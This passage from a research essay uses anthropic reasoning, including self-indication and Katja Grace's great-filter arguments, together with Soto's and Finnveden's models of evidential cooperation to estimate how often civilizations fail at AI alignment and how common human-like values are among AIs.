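Simulations could have a larger effect. In Matolcsi's bargain, only civilizations that solved alignment run simulations of worlds about to develop advanced AI. If the people in those simulations are conscious, a low failure rate means many more observers who seem to be in humanity's position, so self-indication would favour a low rate. But someone who reasons this way should also suspect that they are in a simulation, where what they observe may be a poor guide to the world outside.

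Katja Grace used self-indication to reach a different conclusion in *SIA doomsday* (2010), arguing that much of the great filter probably lies ahead of humanity. Suppose that only one planet in a million produces a civilization that spreads through space. If the filter comes early, only one planet in a million reaches humanity's stage, and its civilization goes on to spread. If the filter comes late, all million planets reach humanity's stage and all but one stop there. The late filter puts a million times as many civilizations in humanity's position, so self-indication strongly favours it.

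In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace applies this to AI. If Earth's AI spread across the reachable universe, humanity would be the first civilization in its part of the universe to pass the whole filter, which is unlikely under self-indication. Grace emphasizes that this counts against an expanding AI whether it is friendly or unfriendly, so the argument doesn't directly support a high or low failure rate. It is compatible with Garrett's early collapse, but also with civilizations that keep an aligned AI at home or never build superintelligent AI. Grace adds that under self-sampling, how likely an expanding AI is again depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class.

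Critics of self-indication object that it lets people conclude that the universe is crowded without looking at it. Those who reject it for this reason, and also limit the reference class to observers who live before the outcome, should draw no conclusion about the failure rate from their own existence. They can still learn from how AI development on Earth is going.

### Civilizations and AIs with the same values

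Models of acausal cooperation also use the failure rate. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends making AI cooperative towards other value systems even if it turns out misaligned, in part because distant agents who reason similarly may do the same. To compare this with ordinary alignment work, researchers need to know how many distant agents share human values.

Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, defines one such quantity as the share of agents that hold given values, weighted by the resources they control. Here the agents are AIs, and the share can be written *F*. But the species that decide how to build the AIs make the decisions that might resemble humanity's, so Soto also needs *C*, the share of civilizations that hold the same values.

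To connect the two, Soto assumes for simplicity that alignment is about equally hard for every civilization, so each succeeds with the same probability *s*. A civilization with the given values produces an AI that shares them if it succeeds, and not otherwise. A civilization with other values can produce such an AI only by accident, if it fails. Soto assumes that these accidents happen as often as the values occur among AIs in general. Then

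*F* = *Cs* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *s*)*F*,

which gives

*F* = *Cs* / (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *s*)).

Suppose 10% of civilizations have human-like values and 80% of all civilizations fail. The formula then gives 7.1% as the share of AIs with human-like values. This is surprisingly close to 10% given the failure rate, because of the assumption about accidents. Soto notes that training might almost never produce human values unless someone aimed for them. If it never produced them by accident, *F* would be *Cs*, or only 2%.

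The assumption that alignment is equally hard for every species also matters. Suppose species with human-like values succeed at alignment only 20% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 56%. Then 3.1% of AIs would have human-like values, whereas Soto's formula gives 9.3% using the average. If humans are much worse placed than most species, as Soares thinks, human values should be rarer among AIs than among civilizations, even if most civilizations succeed. The formula also assumes that every AI controls equal resources, so *F* would change if misaligned AIs took more galaxies.

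Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, asks how much acausal cooperation should increase one's interest in helping a random civilization, compared with promoting one's own values. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds. In his model, *f* is the average overlap between one's own values and those of another civilization. One's choice makes similar choices elsewhere more likely, by an average of *a* among civilizations that share one's values and *b* among those that don't. (Partial overlap counts partly towards each.) Cooperation then multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by

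1 + ((1 − *f*) / *f*) × (*b* / *a*).

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18% and that *b* is a third of *a*, which gives a factor of about 2.5. He calls his numbers terrible and suspects that with more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10.

These figures leave out civilizations run by misaligned AIs, because Finnveden at first assumes that human choices are no evidence about what such AIs do. The failure rate therefore doesn't affect the 2.5. When he later includes these civilizations, he argues that they could at most double the value of helping others. He doesn't expect them to greatly outnumber civilizations guided by evolved values, and he sees less reason to cooperate with the AIs.

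That limit depends on the failure rate and on whom one counts. If half of all civilizations fail, there is one misaligned successor for each civilization that keeps its own values. If 90% fail, there are nine. One could instead count every species at the time it decides how to build its AI, including those that later fail. Misaligned AIs could then never outnumber evolved species, since a species that faced the decision built each one. But in *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden weights agents by their power, and a species with one planet has very little power compared with an AI that controls a thousand galaxies. If 90% of civilizations fail and all AIs are equally powerful, the misaligned AIs would together matter almost as much as the aligned ones, even if human choices had only a tenth as much influence on each misaligned AI as on each aligned one.
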